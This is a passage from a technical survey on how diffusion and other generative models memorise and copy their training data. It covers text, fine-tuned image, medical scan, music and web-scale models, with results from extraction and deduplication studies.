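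A next-token model gets the same prediction tasks from a sequence on every pass. Masking creates new ones, since a sequence of length ℓ has 2^ℓ possible masks. Researchers disagree about which part of this matters:

- Prabhudesai and colleagues hid some input tokens from next-token models, which did not lower the test loss. Training on 16 different token orders brought them close to diffusion, so they credit the variety of orders.
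- Ni and colleagues found that masking 10% of the input helped next-token models but left them well behind. They also credit the extra computation that diffusion models use.
- *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) reports that next-token training on randomly masked input matched diffusion almost exactly, and concludes that the masking is responsible.

The three studies implemented masking differently, which may account for some of the conflict.

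### A rising test loss is not the same as copying

These studies of repeated text measured test loss and accuracy on standard tasks, but none counted copies. Even the two measures they used can disagree. Ni and colleagues trained a next-token model with a billion parameters for 64 passes over 1.5 billion tokens. Its test loss rose, but its answers to multiple-choice questions kept improving. The probabilities it assigned to right and wrong answers both fell, while the gap between them widened.

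Their diffusion model of the same size was still improving after 480 passes over a billion tokens. It chose the right ending for a short passage in 56% of cases, compared with 41% for the next-token model. It kept learning something useful, but these scores do not rule out that it could also recite parts of its training text. Ni and colleagues warn that heavy reuse of data raises the risk of memorisation.

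A model can copy training text even while its test loss falls. The loss averages over all tokens, so storing a few rare strings, such as email addresses, hardly affects it. Detecting these strings requires a direct test.

Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, trained a diffusion model and a next-token model, each with 1.1 billion parameters, in the same way on the same text. They then trained both for one pass over the Enron emails, a public archive of company messages. At 3,000 places where an email address occurs, they gave each model the preceding 100 tokens. They counted an address as memorised if the model had at least an even chance of producing it exactly within 10,000 attempts. This test is lenient, since an address passes if about one attempt in 14,000 succeeds.

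The next-token model had memorised 213 addresses and the diffusion model 16. When the diffusion model had to fill in all the hidden tokens in one step, the count fell to zero. For LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters and far more training, the count was 179 when it filled in one token per step and 9 when it filled in all of them in a single step. The minimiser also copies less when it fills several gaps at once, because doing so mixes training sequences. Among diffusion models with 170 million to 1.1 billion parameters, larger models also copied more.

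The result depends on which tokens the model is given. Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, trained LLaDA-8B further for five passes over 10,000 sequences. They then took 100-token passages from that training set and hid half of the tokens in each.

| Visible tokens | Passages restored exactly | Hidden tokens restored |
|---|---|---|
| First 50 | 0.18% | 5.1% |
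| 25 at each end | 0.41% | 8.3% |
| 50 scattered at random | 0.37% | 56.2% |

When half of a text's tokens are visible and scattered throughout it, many of the hidden ones are easy to guess. The model can then restore more than half of the hidden tokens and still almost never reproduce a whole passage, so a high share of restored tokens is weak evidence of copying.

Wang and Asokan confirmed that diffusion models reproduce fewer email addresses from their training data than next-token models do when given only the preceding text. After five passes over 10,000 Enron messages, the diffusion model LLaDA-8B reproduced 16.3% of the addresses exactly, compared with 35.9% for LLaMA-2-7B, a next-token model of similar size. When LLaDA-8B was also given the text after the address, it reproduced 40.5%, compared with 1.4% before it had trained on the emails. LLaMA-2-7B still reproduced more, about 50%,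 when the researchers used the following text to choose among its guesses.

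## Fine-tuning and medical scans: large models on small datasets

Training a large network on a few hundred examples is unusual in text generation but common in other fields. Developers fine-tune image generators on a small set of pictures to adapt them to a new subject, and many medical scan datasets are small because hospitals can't freely share patient data.

### Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on a few hundred photographs

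Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on new data. Gu and colleagues took Stable Diffusion, which had already been trained on billions of captioned images, and fine-tuned it on photographs of ten kinds of object, such as churches, parachutes and golf balls. Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, in which an encoder compresses each image, a U-Net denoises the compressed version, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. The researchers fine-tuned only the U-Net.

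The prompt was either the same for every photograph ("a picture") or named the photograph's class. The table gives the share of copies among 10,000 generated images.

| Method and prompt | n = 400 | n = 500 | n = 800 | n = 1,000 | n = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, class named | 46.89% | 38.79% | 20.46% | 10.67% | 0.21% |
| Full fine-tuning, same prompt | 21.95% | 20.63% | 7.30% | 2.85% | 0.06% |
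| Rank 1,024, class named | 8.77% | 2.07% | 0.04% | 0% | 0% |
| Rank 256, class named | 5.22% | 0.25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rank 16, class named | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first two rows show that a model already trained on a vast dataset can still copy a small new one. They also show that labels have the same effect here as in models trained from scratch.

Copying fell as the dataset grew, but this experiment can't separate the effect of having more photographs from the effect of training on each one fewer times. Every run processed 400,000 images in total, in about 6,250 training steps, so the model went through 400 photographs 1,000 times but through 2,000 photographs only 200 times. If memorisation time is proportional to dataset size, the model with 2,000 photographs was only a fifth as far towards memorising them. Its 0.21% was measured after short training, and five times as many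 steps might have produced many more copies.

### Rank as a limit on what training can change

The last three rows come from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular way to fine-tune large models with less memory. LoRA leaves the original weights alone. To a weight matrix W it adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

Training changes only the matrices B, which has r columns, and A, which has r rows, where r is the rank. The product BA is a sum of r terms, each of which detects one pattern in the layer's input and adds one pattern to its output. At rank 16, fine-tuning can therefore change how the layer responds to at most 16 independent input patterns. A network probably needs many such changes to reproduce hundreds of photographs, so the rank limits its capacity to store new images even though the full network is as large as before.

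Rank is a better guide to this capacity than the number of trainable parameters. Take a matrix with 1,280 rows and 1,280 columns, which has about 1.64 million weights:

| Rank | Trainable numbers | Share of the full matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 40,960 | 2.5% |
| 256 | 655,360 | 40% |
| 1,024 | 2,621,440 | 160% |

At rank 1,024, LoRA trains more numbers than the matrix contains, yet it still can't make every possible change to it.

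The comparison between ranks isolates the effect of trainable capacity fairly well, because the photographs, the number of passes and the learning rate were the same. The comparison with full fine-tuning is less controlled, because the learning rate was three times as high for LoRA and developers usually apply LoRA to only some of a network's matrices. The absence of copies at rank 16 does not prove that such a model could never copy, since a low rank may also slow down learning. Gu and colleagues report only copy rates for these runs, so it is unclear how well the low-rank models learned the new classes.

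### Captions and training length

Somepalli, Singla and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the same ten classes in *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023), two years before other researchers timed the start of copying. They trained for 100,000 steps in batches of 16 and generated 4,000 images per model. They found each generated image's highest SSCD similarity to a training image and recorded the 95th percentile of these scores, rather than counting copies.

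Somepalli and colleagues varied only the captions. Copying was weakest when all images shared one caption and strongest when each had its own description, written by a captioning model. Captions of six random tokens led to an intermediate amount of copying, although they were the most distinctive. The researchers conclude that a caption best helps a model retrieve a stored image when it is both distinctive and related to the image's content.

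Random labels, by contrast, led to about as much copying as true ones in Gu and colleagues' models, which were trained from scratch. The difference may be due to the text encoder, which turns captions into numbers for the U-Net. It had been trained on ordinary language and stayed fixed during fine-tuning, so it may have represented random strings poorly. When Somepalli and colleagues trained the encoder too, copying increased for every type of caption, most of all for the descriptions and the random strings.

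The model with individual descriptions also had by far the best FID, 17.7 against about 40 to 47 for the others. Choosing a model by FID would therefore again have favoured copying.

Varying the captions for each image reduces the effect without changing the dataset's size, the network or the training time. On 10,000 web images, adding 20 machine-written captions per image to the original lowered the similarity score from 0.638 to 0.420.

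Copying also increased with training length. In another experiment, Somepalli and colleagues trained on different fractions of 100,000 web images and found less copying from larger sets. They fixed the number of training steps, so models trained on larger sets again made fewer passes over each image.

Favero and colleagues later used the same code to find when copying begins. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on up to 8,192 captioned web images for 262,144 steps, or 512 passes over the largest set. The training loss and the loss on 1,024 held-out images fell together, then separated after a time again proportional to n. At step 8,192, the generated images were about as similar to their nearest training images as real images in the collection are to one another. By the end, this similarity had doubled, and some generated images were clear copies.

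Favero and colleagues treat step 8,192 as the early-stopping point. By then the model had made only 16 passes over the 8,192 images, whereas their CIFAR-10 network took up to about 2,000 passes to begin copying. Fine-tuning may therefore leave much less time before copying starts. However, the fine-tuned model had also already been trained on other data, and it used individual captions and smaller batches, so the comparison can't show which of these differences matters.

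### Models trained on patient scans

Hospitals could in principle share synthetic scans instead of real ones, but this would protect patients only if the synthetic scans are not copies. In *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024) tested for such copying in latent diffusion models trained from scratch, without captions or labels. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the study in August 2025.

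Their test for copies has to recognise a scan that a model has flipped, rotated or slightly brightened. A separate network turns each scan into a short list of numbers, and the researchers compute the correlation between the lists of real and synthetic scans. They set the threshold so that only 5% of training scans have a match above it among real scans kept out of training. They then generate as many scans as the training set contains. For the more realistic of the two 3D models they tested, and for their X-ray model, the results were:

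| Training set | Training scans reproduced | Synthetic scans that are copies |
|---|---|---|
| 242 CT volumes of heart arteries | 40.5% | 83.1% |
| 904 MRI volumes of knees | 48.3% | 87.4% |
| 1,000 MRI volumes of brains | 30.8% | 51.0% |
| 10,000 chest X-rays | 32.6% | 54.5% |

These rates cannot be compared with those from the one-third test, which is stricter. Two experts examined 50 of the detected X-ray copies. Each rejected six and judged most of the rest to be copies with small changes, such as missing blood vessels. Copies with such changes could still identify a patient.

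The four rows don't isolate the effect of dataset size either. The collections differ in body part, resolution and number of dimensions. The 3D models also all trained for about 150,000 steps with batches of 20, which is roughly 12,400 passes over the CT volumes but 3,000 over the brain scans.

### Separating dataset size from training time

Dar and colleagues did isolate dataset size in a further experiment, by training on different numbers of scans from the same collection. They ran the comparison twice, once with a fixed number of steps and once with a fixed number of passes. Few other studies have done both. For X-rays, the share of synthetic scans that were copies was:

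| Training X-rays | After 100,000 steps | After 3,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| 10,000 | 13.9% | 51.4% |
| 20,000 | 9.8% | 39.9% |

The results for 5,000 X-rays are identical, which suggests that 3,000 passes through 5,000 X-rays take about 100,000 steps. The same number of passes should then take about 200,000 steps for 10,000 X-rays and 400,000 for 20,000.

The dataset and network are the same within each row, so the difference between its two columns comes from training time. With 10,000 X-rays, about twice as much training raised the share of copies from 13.9% to 51.4%. In the last column, the number of passes is the same for every dataset, and copying still declined as the dataset grew. The middle column falls so steeply because it combines both effects.

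The lowest figure, 9.8% for 20,000 X-rays, may not reflect any copying. When the researchers tested the synthetic scans against real X-rays that the model had never processed, about 8% still counted as copies.

For brain scans, the effect of dataset size was mixed. After 2,000 passes through the training data, the model had reproduced 14.3% of its training scans when trained on 1,000 and 7.4% when trained on 5,000, but the share of synthetic scans that were copies rose from 24.8% to 32.4%. The model trained on 5,000 scans reproduced 368 of them, on average more than four times each. A larger dataset can therefore lower the average patient's risk of having their scan copied while increasing the number of copies in a shared collection.

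In all four collections, the number of reproduced scans rose as training continued. For X-rays, the FID stopped improving after about 33,000 steps, so most of the 200,000 steps in the main run added copies without a lasting gain in measured quality. Bonnaire and colleagues found the same pattern on faces. On the 3D scans, the FID did not help in choosing when to stop, because it fluctuated throughout training and was about equal for two models of the brain scans, although radiologists found one much better.

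### Smaller networks and altered scans

To isolate the effect of model size, Dar and colleagues trained three networks on each collection. The 3D networks had 68, 191 and 442 million parameters, and the X-ray networks had 25, 171 and 270 million. The table shows the share of synthetic scans that were copies.

| Training set | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 242 CT volumes | 79.8% | 85.5% | 76.0% |
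| 904 knee volumes | 34.5% | 87.4% | 90.0% |
| 1,000 brain volumes | 15.9% | 45.9% | 44.8% |
| 10,000 X-rays | 6.0% | 54.5% | 51.3% |

Going from the small to the medium network greatly increased copying in three of the four collections, but increasing the size further made little difference. The researchers suspect that the exception, a collection of 242 CT volumes, is small enough for even the small network to memorise. The levelling off in larger networks is harder to explain, since Gu and colleagues found that copying kept rising with width. Longer training might have let the small networks catch up, as it did in those experiments.

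Dar and colleagues also tried data augmentation, randomly flipping and slightly rotating the training scans. This cut the share of copies from 54.5% to 7.3% for X-rays and from 51.0% to 6.4% for brain scans, but only from 83.1% to 76.3% for CT volumes. Augmentation acts somewhat like enlarging the dataset, but the added scans may not resemble real ones. The brain model trained with augmentation produced unrealistic images, so part of its drop in copying came from poor image quality.

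### Following one marked scan

Average copy rates are a poor measure of the risk that a model will copy one patient's unusual scan. In *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging*, Dombrowski and Kainz (2026) studied this risk by adding an artificial feature, such as a grey circle, to a single training image. They trained one classifier to detect the feature and another to recognise the image it was in, then counted the generated images that both classifiers flagged.

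A model that only copied its training images would produce the marked image, on average, once in as many samples as there are training images. For the model trained on 1,080 retina photographs, that is about 46 times in 50,000 samples, and the marked image appeared 52 times. For the model trained on 4,708 chest X-rays, the expected count was about 11, and the image appeared twice. The models trained on three larger collections, of about 12,000 to 78,000 images, never produced it. Dombrowski and Kainz place the change from copying to generalisation near 5,000 images. But the collections showed different organs and all models trained for 30,000 steps, so the type of image and the number of passes through the data changed along with dataset size.

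Their test on a single collection of larger chest X-rays is more informative:

| Training X-rays | Marked scan expected from pure copying | Marked scan found |
|---|---|---|
| 875 | 34.3 | 47 |
| 1,750 | 17.1 | 5 |
| 3,500 | 8.6 | 1 |

The counts fall much faster than they would if the models made the same total number of copies, spread over more scans. But each count depends on one marked image, and some images are easier to memorise than others.

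A model may still be able to reproduce a scan even when the count is low. Dombrowski and Kainz also added noise to the marked image and used the model to remove it. With 3,500 training X-rays, the model generated the scan only once from pure noise, but it could still restore the scan from a point about two thirds of the way through the noising process. Someone with a damaged or partial version of a scan might therefore recover more than ordinary sampling would reveal.

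The models never transferred the artificial feature to a new image. They either left it out or reproduced the whole scan that contained it. Preventing copying may therefore also remove rare medical features from the synthetic data.

### Music models and traces without copies

*A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) cites 2024 measurements by Bralios and colleagues in which memorisation in latent diffusion models of audio also grew as the training set shrank.

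*Where Flow Matching Leaks* (Sesmat, Meseguer-Brocal and Peeters, 2026), a newer study from Télécom Paris and the streaming service Deezer, looks for traces of the training data in models that may not produce any copies. It measures how much better a model reconstructs training examples than held-out ones. The study examines flow matching, a close relative of diffusion used in several music and image generators. Training mixes each example with noise in proportion λ to 1 − λ, and the network predicts the difference between the example and the noise.

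This advantage was greatest at intermediate values of λ, much as Kaiser and Kollmann found for diffusion models. It grew during training while the usual validation measures remained stable. The average loss can hide it because averaging over all λ dilutes a gap that is large only at intermediate values, and because the network may still be improving on new examples while it fits peculiarities of the training examples.

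For dataset size, the study offers a formula instead of an experiment. In a linear model fitted to Gaussian data, the expected advantage is proportional to

(n − 1) / (n(n − 2))

which is close to 1/n for large n, so doubling the dataset roughly halves the trace. The derivation pairs each example with a single fixed noise sample, while real training draws new noise on every pass. It therefore doesn't predict how the trace grows over a long fine-tuning run on a few hundred songs.

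Sesmat and colleagues used the measured differences to train a classifier that distinguishes piano recordings in the training set from others. Stopping training at the lowest validation loss may prevent audible copies, but someone may still be able to tell whose recordings a developer used.

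## Copying in models trained on web-scale data

Researchers have obtained near-exact copies of training images from several models trained on hundreds of millions of images. Memorisation time grows in proportion to the dataset size, n, so these models should have finished training long before they copied any images. But this linear rule comes from experiments in which most images appear only once, whereas web datasets contain some images hundreds of times.

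### The first counts

In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) generated an image from each of 9,000 randomly chosen captions in the training data of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They searched for matches in 12 million training images, less than 0.6% of the total, so they probably missed many copies.

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes, Carlini and colleagues (2023) looked for near-identical copies of whole images. They chose the 350,000 training images with the most near-duplicates, generated 500 images from each one's caption, and looked for captions that kept producing almost the same picture. A strict pixel test confirmed copies of 94 training images, and inspection by eye brought the total to 109, or about one in 3,200 of the images most at risk of being copied.

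| Model | Prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated images | 109 training images copied |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | captions of 10,000 unusual images | none copied |
| Imagen | captions of the 1,000 most-duplicated images | 23 copied |
| Imagen | captions of 500 unusual images | 3 copied |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 9,000 random training captions | about 170 generated images (1.88%) with SSCD similarity above 0.5 |
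| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 100,000 prompts from real users | about 1,200 generated images (1.2%) with SSCD similarity above 0.5 |

The last row comes from the 2023 study by Somepalli and colleagues, who searched about 40% of the training data. Their percentages are much higher than one in 3,200 partly because they also counted reconstructive memorisation, in which a particular object or person reappears in an otherwise different picture. *SolidMark* (2025) distinguishes this from pixel-level memorisation, which reproduces a whole training image. Some of the 2023 study's matches were also false alarms caused by simple textures.

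Google's Imagen copied more than Stable Diffusion. Nasr and colleagues attribute this to its greater capacity, longer training and smaller dataset, but because the models differ in all three, the comparison can't separate their effects. The test on duplicated images was also uneven. It used the 1,000 most duplicated images for Imagen and the 350,000 most duplicated for Stable Diffusion, and images with more duplicates are more likely to be copied. The comparison on unusual images is fairer, and Imagen was the only one of the two to copy any of them.

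### How repetition could shorten the time to memorise

An image that appears k times among n training entries has probability k/n instead of 1/n. If that probability sets how fast the network learns the detail around an image, as in the kernel theory, the network should memorise a repeated image about k times sooner. This is an inference from the linear rule, because the experiments behind it did not vary k.

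Nasr and colleagues put Stable Diffusion's training set at 160 million images. An image that appears 100 times makes up one in 1.6 million of these, so the network should memorise it as early as it would an image that appears once in a set of 1.6 million. If an ordinary image takes 2,000 passes through the data to memorise, roughly the upper limit for Favero's CIFAR-10 network, the repeated one takes 20. A model trained for 50 passes would then copy the repeated image but not the ordinary ones. The 2,000 figure is only illustrative, because the number of passes depends on the network, the batch size and the captions.

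Repetition matters only when some images are repeated more than others. Somepalli and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that a dataset with every image repeated 1,000 times should yield the same model as one with no repeats, given the same number of updates. In their experiment, the training images that the model's outputs closely matched had 34.1 near-exact duplicates on average, compared with 11.6 for a random training image. Most of the images that Nasr's team extracted from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 duplicates, but the team had deliberately searched among duplicated images.

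### Experiments with planted duplicates

López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026), in *From Modes to Memories*, controlled the number of copies. They added images from four sources to 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, including each added image between one and 32 times, and drew 100,000 samples from the trained model. The added images began to appear in the samples at about eight copies, whatever their source. A model that had fully memorised its training set would have generated even an image included once about nine times, so chance in sampling does not explain why images with fewer copies were absent.

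The inference predicts such a threshold because, at any point in training, only images with enough copies are past their memorisation time. A threshold of eight would mean that training had lasted about an eighth of the time an unrepeated image needs. To test the factor of k itself, one would have to check that the threshold falls in inverse proportion to training time.

Further copies hardly change how firmly a model holds an image. López Amado and colleagues measure this by the critical scale, the largest noise level at which the denoiser, applied over and over to its own output, stays close to the image it started from. For the exact minimiser and an image with a single neighbour, they prove that the critical scale is approximately

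d / √(2 log(1/θ))

where d is the distance to the neighbour and θ is the image's share of the probability, assumed to be small. Going from 8 to 800 copies among 50,000 images should raise it by a factor of about 1.45. In a network trained on the full CIFAR-10 set with 64 repeated images, the measured factor was 1.38.

Copies of those 64 images made up a third of that network's samples. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) also duplicated part of CIFAR-10 and found that EDM memorised the duplicated images while generalising on the rest. One network can therefore be past the memorisation time for some images and well short of it for others.

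### Removing duplicates helps, but not completely

Networks trained on a small dataset evidently copy unrepeated images as well as repeated ones. Nasr and colleagues removed 5,275 near-duplicates from CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, and the number of training images copied in about a million samples fell only from 1,280 to 986. If repetition were the only cause, removing duplicates would end copying in any model whose training stops well before the ordinary memorisation time. The researchers expected deduplication to work better on web-scale data.

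*Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), which introduced Stable Diffusion 3, supports that expectation. Its developers trained small models on their data before and after deduplication and ran a similar extraction test. Deduplication cut the number of potentially memorised images by a factor of five.

Gu and colleagues found that EDM produced no copies when trained on the full CIFAR-10 dataset, but this may only mean that copying is rare. Two publicly released diffusion models trained on the same 50,000 images copied 232 and 301 of them in a million samples. At that rate, the 10,000 samples that Gu's team examined would contain only two or three copies.

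The effect of repeating an image depends on its captions. In a slice of Stable Diffusion's training data, Somepalli and colleagues found about 50 pictures with at least 250 near-identical versions each. Stable Diffusion 1.4 copied some of them, but only where the captions were similar too. Version 2.1, trained on deduplicated data, copied almost none of these pictures, though it still copied others. When they fine-tuned models on repeated images, copying rose with repetition if the caption stayed the same and fell if each repeat had a different caption. The image's share k/n rises in both cases, so a larger share does not always mean more copying. For text-to-image models, k should probably count repeats of an image together with its caption.

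Deduplication can also miss images that share only a part. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, obtained copies from Stable Diffusion 2.0, Deep Image Floyd and Midjourney v4. Some were what he calls template verbatims, which reproduce most of a training image but vary part of it, and they occur even in systems with deduplicated training data. Similarly, Somepalli's team found in 2022 that about 20% of the images generated from prompts for wall-art prints contained the same sofa. If a shop shows hundreds of different prints above one sofa, a filter for near-identical images may keep every photograph because each is unique, leaving the sofa in the training set hundreds of times.

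### Newer image and video models

Copies of whole images now seem to be rare, but the evidence is thin. *Finding DoRI* (2025) notes that more recent models train on better-deduplicated data and memorise less. It also says that only Stable Diffusion 1.4 has a comprehensive public list of prompts that lead to copies, which rules out comparable studies of other models. Researchers therefore still test older models. *Broken Memories* (2026), for example, uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) describes near-duplicates as difficult to elicit from modern models, and only about 25 of the 1,200 pairs in its evaluation set are near-duplicates, but it also tests nothing later than version 2.1.

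*Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) found no credible copies among 2,500 images from each of two text-to-image models. However, it compared the images with 2,500 works by human artists, not with the models' training data, so it would have missed almost any copy of a training image.

For video, the choice of prompts makes a large difference. In *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) used as prompts the captions of the 500 most-duplicated clips in WebVid-10M, a public training dataset. They counted a video as copying content if any frame closely matched a training frame, and as copying motion if its movement matched over several frames.

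| Model | Content copied | Motion copied |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | 18.0% | 33.1% |
| LaVie | 20.2% | 25.3% |
| VideoCrafter1 | 3.8% | 19.3% |
| VideoCrafter2 | 3.9% | 22.7% |

In *VMDT*, Potter, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead sampled 1,000 captions from a common training collection, without targeting duplicates. They tested seven open and commercial models and found generally weak memorisation, except in VideoCrafter2, which sometimes added watermarks from copyrighted training videos. Like the sofa, a watermark appears in many otherwise different training examples.

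Outsiders can't make a comparable count for a commercial model whose training data are secret. A low extraction count also wouldn't prove that a model had memorised little. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that a test covers only certain prompts and can miss memorised data that other prompts would reveal.

### Examples made of common parts come first

Many kinds of model memorise some images more easily than others. Nasr and colleagues compared the 1,280 CIFAR-10 images that their diffusion models copied with 361 copied by a generative adversarial network. The two sets shared 244 images, compared with about ten expected by chance. Repetition may explain part of the overlap, but *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* shows that some examples are still memorised more easily than others when every training example is unique.

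The training set consists of 20,000 distinct 16-token strings from a version of the Random Hierarchy Model, the artificial grammar that Favero's team also used. About 6.4 billion strings are valid. Each symbol can expand by four rules, which are unequally likely at one chosen level of the tree. In one setting, their probabilities are 48%, 24%, 16% and 12%. A string is prototypical if it is made of common parts, which gives it a high log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities of the rules that produced it. If the unequal rules are at the lowest level, each string uses eight of them, so a string built from the most common is 4⁸, or about 65,000, times as likely as one built from the rarest.

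The researchers generated 100,000 strings at each checkpoint, and more probable training strings appeared earlier on average. Chance explains little of this, because a model that had learned only the rules would generate even the most probable string about once in 35 million samples. A plausible reason is that the network learns a common part from every example that contains it, so that part has far more than 1/n of the probability.

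The pattern disappeared when the unequal rules were at the top of the tree. The researchers suggest that the network doesn't form a separate representation of the topmost symbol, though they may also have sampled too rarely to see the effect.

They found the same order in a model with 109 million parameters trained on 10,000 CelebA faces. They estimated each face's likelihood from 38 labelled attributes, such as baldness or lipstick, and the combinations they occur in. The model copied faces with common combinations earlier than faces with rarer ones.

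### Parts before wholes

Measuring the copying of parts takes some care, since a model that follows the grammar will sometimes produce a half-string that is also in the training set. The researchers correct for this with

λ = (observed share − expected share) / (1 − expected share)

If 20% of valid half-strings are in the training set but 36% of the generated ones are, λ is (0.36 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.2, as if the model copied a fifth of its half-strings and drew the rest at random from all valid ones. In the experiments, λ rose while tests for complete copies still found almost none.

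Around the time copying began, the models also produced the most common parts too often and neglected rare ones, which the researchers call "slop". The test loss usually started to rise before this happened, so early stopping can prevent it, but a developer who saves the network only occasionally may miss the right point to stop.

### What width changes

The study's widest network had a width of 4,096, 16 times that of the narrowest, at 256. Within 4,000 passes, more than 95% of the widest network's outputs were copies. If width affected only speed, as in the 1/W rule, the narrowest network should have reached that level by pass 64,000, but it barely reached 10% after 100,000. This suggests that the narrowest network was slower and also lacked the capacity to memorise the training set.

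The generalisation window shrank as width grew, so a developer who moves to a wider network would have to stop training sooner and time the stop more precisely. It is unknown how far this applies to web-scale image models, because the experiment used one small grammar and the same learning rate for every width.

Narrowing the network only partly prevents memorisation. A network of width 256 produced few complete copies, but it still memorised parts and was more biased towards the most common ones than the wider networks were. When trained on faces, a model with 63 million parameters began copying later than the one with 109 million, but it spent longer overproducing common features.

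### Unusual examples leave traces without appearing in samples

Other evidence suggests that unusual images are the most exposed. Nasr and colleagues tested whether they could tell that a given CIFAR-10 image had been in the training set, and the easiest images to identify looked very different from the rest. This result is compatible with the study of prototypical examples because that study records when an example first appears among samples, whereas Nasr's test starts with a given image.

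López Amado and colleagues measured both in the same networks. Among planted images that never appeared in 100,000 samples, the critical scale flagged 88% of the coloured handwritten digits, which look least like CIFAR-10 images, but only 26% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 images. An isolated image has no close neighbours to draw the denoiser away from it, so the network can retain it after few repetitions. However, the image has such a low probability that generation rarely produces it. This suggests that ordinary sampling poses less risk to the owner of an unusual photograph than someone who already has the picture and checks whether a developer trained on it.

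### Choosing a stopping time for one image

An average memorisation time can be badly wrong for a particular image, such as one repeated in the dataset. Favero and colleagues propose measuring the memorisation time on small subsets and extrapolating to the full dataset. Suppose the full dataset has a million entries and one photograph appears in it 100 times. A random subset of 10,000 contains one copy on average, so the photograph looks like any other image there. Under the linear rule, copying should then start after 100 times as many training steps on the full dataset as on the subset.

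But the photograph's share of the data is one in 10,000 in both cases. If that share determines when the network memorises the photograph, the network will start copying it after about the same number of steps on the full dataset as on the subset. The extrapolated stopping time would then be 100 times too late for this photograph, even if it were exactly right for images that appear once.
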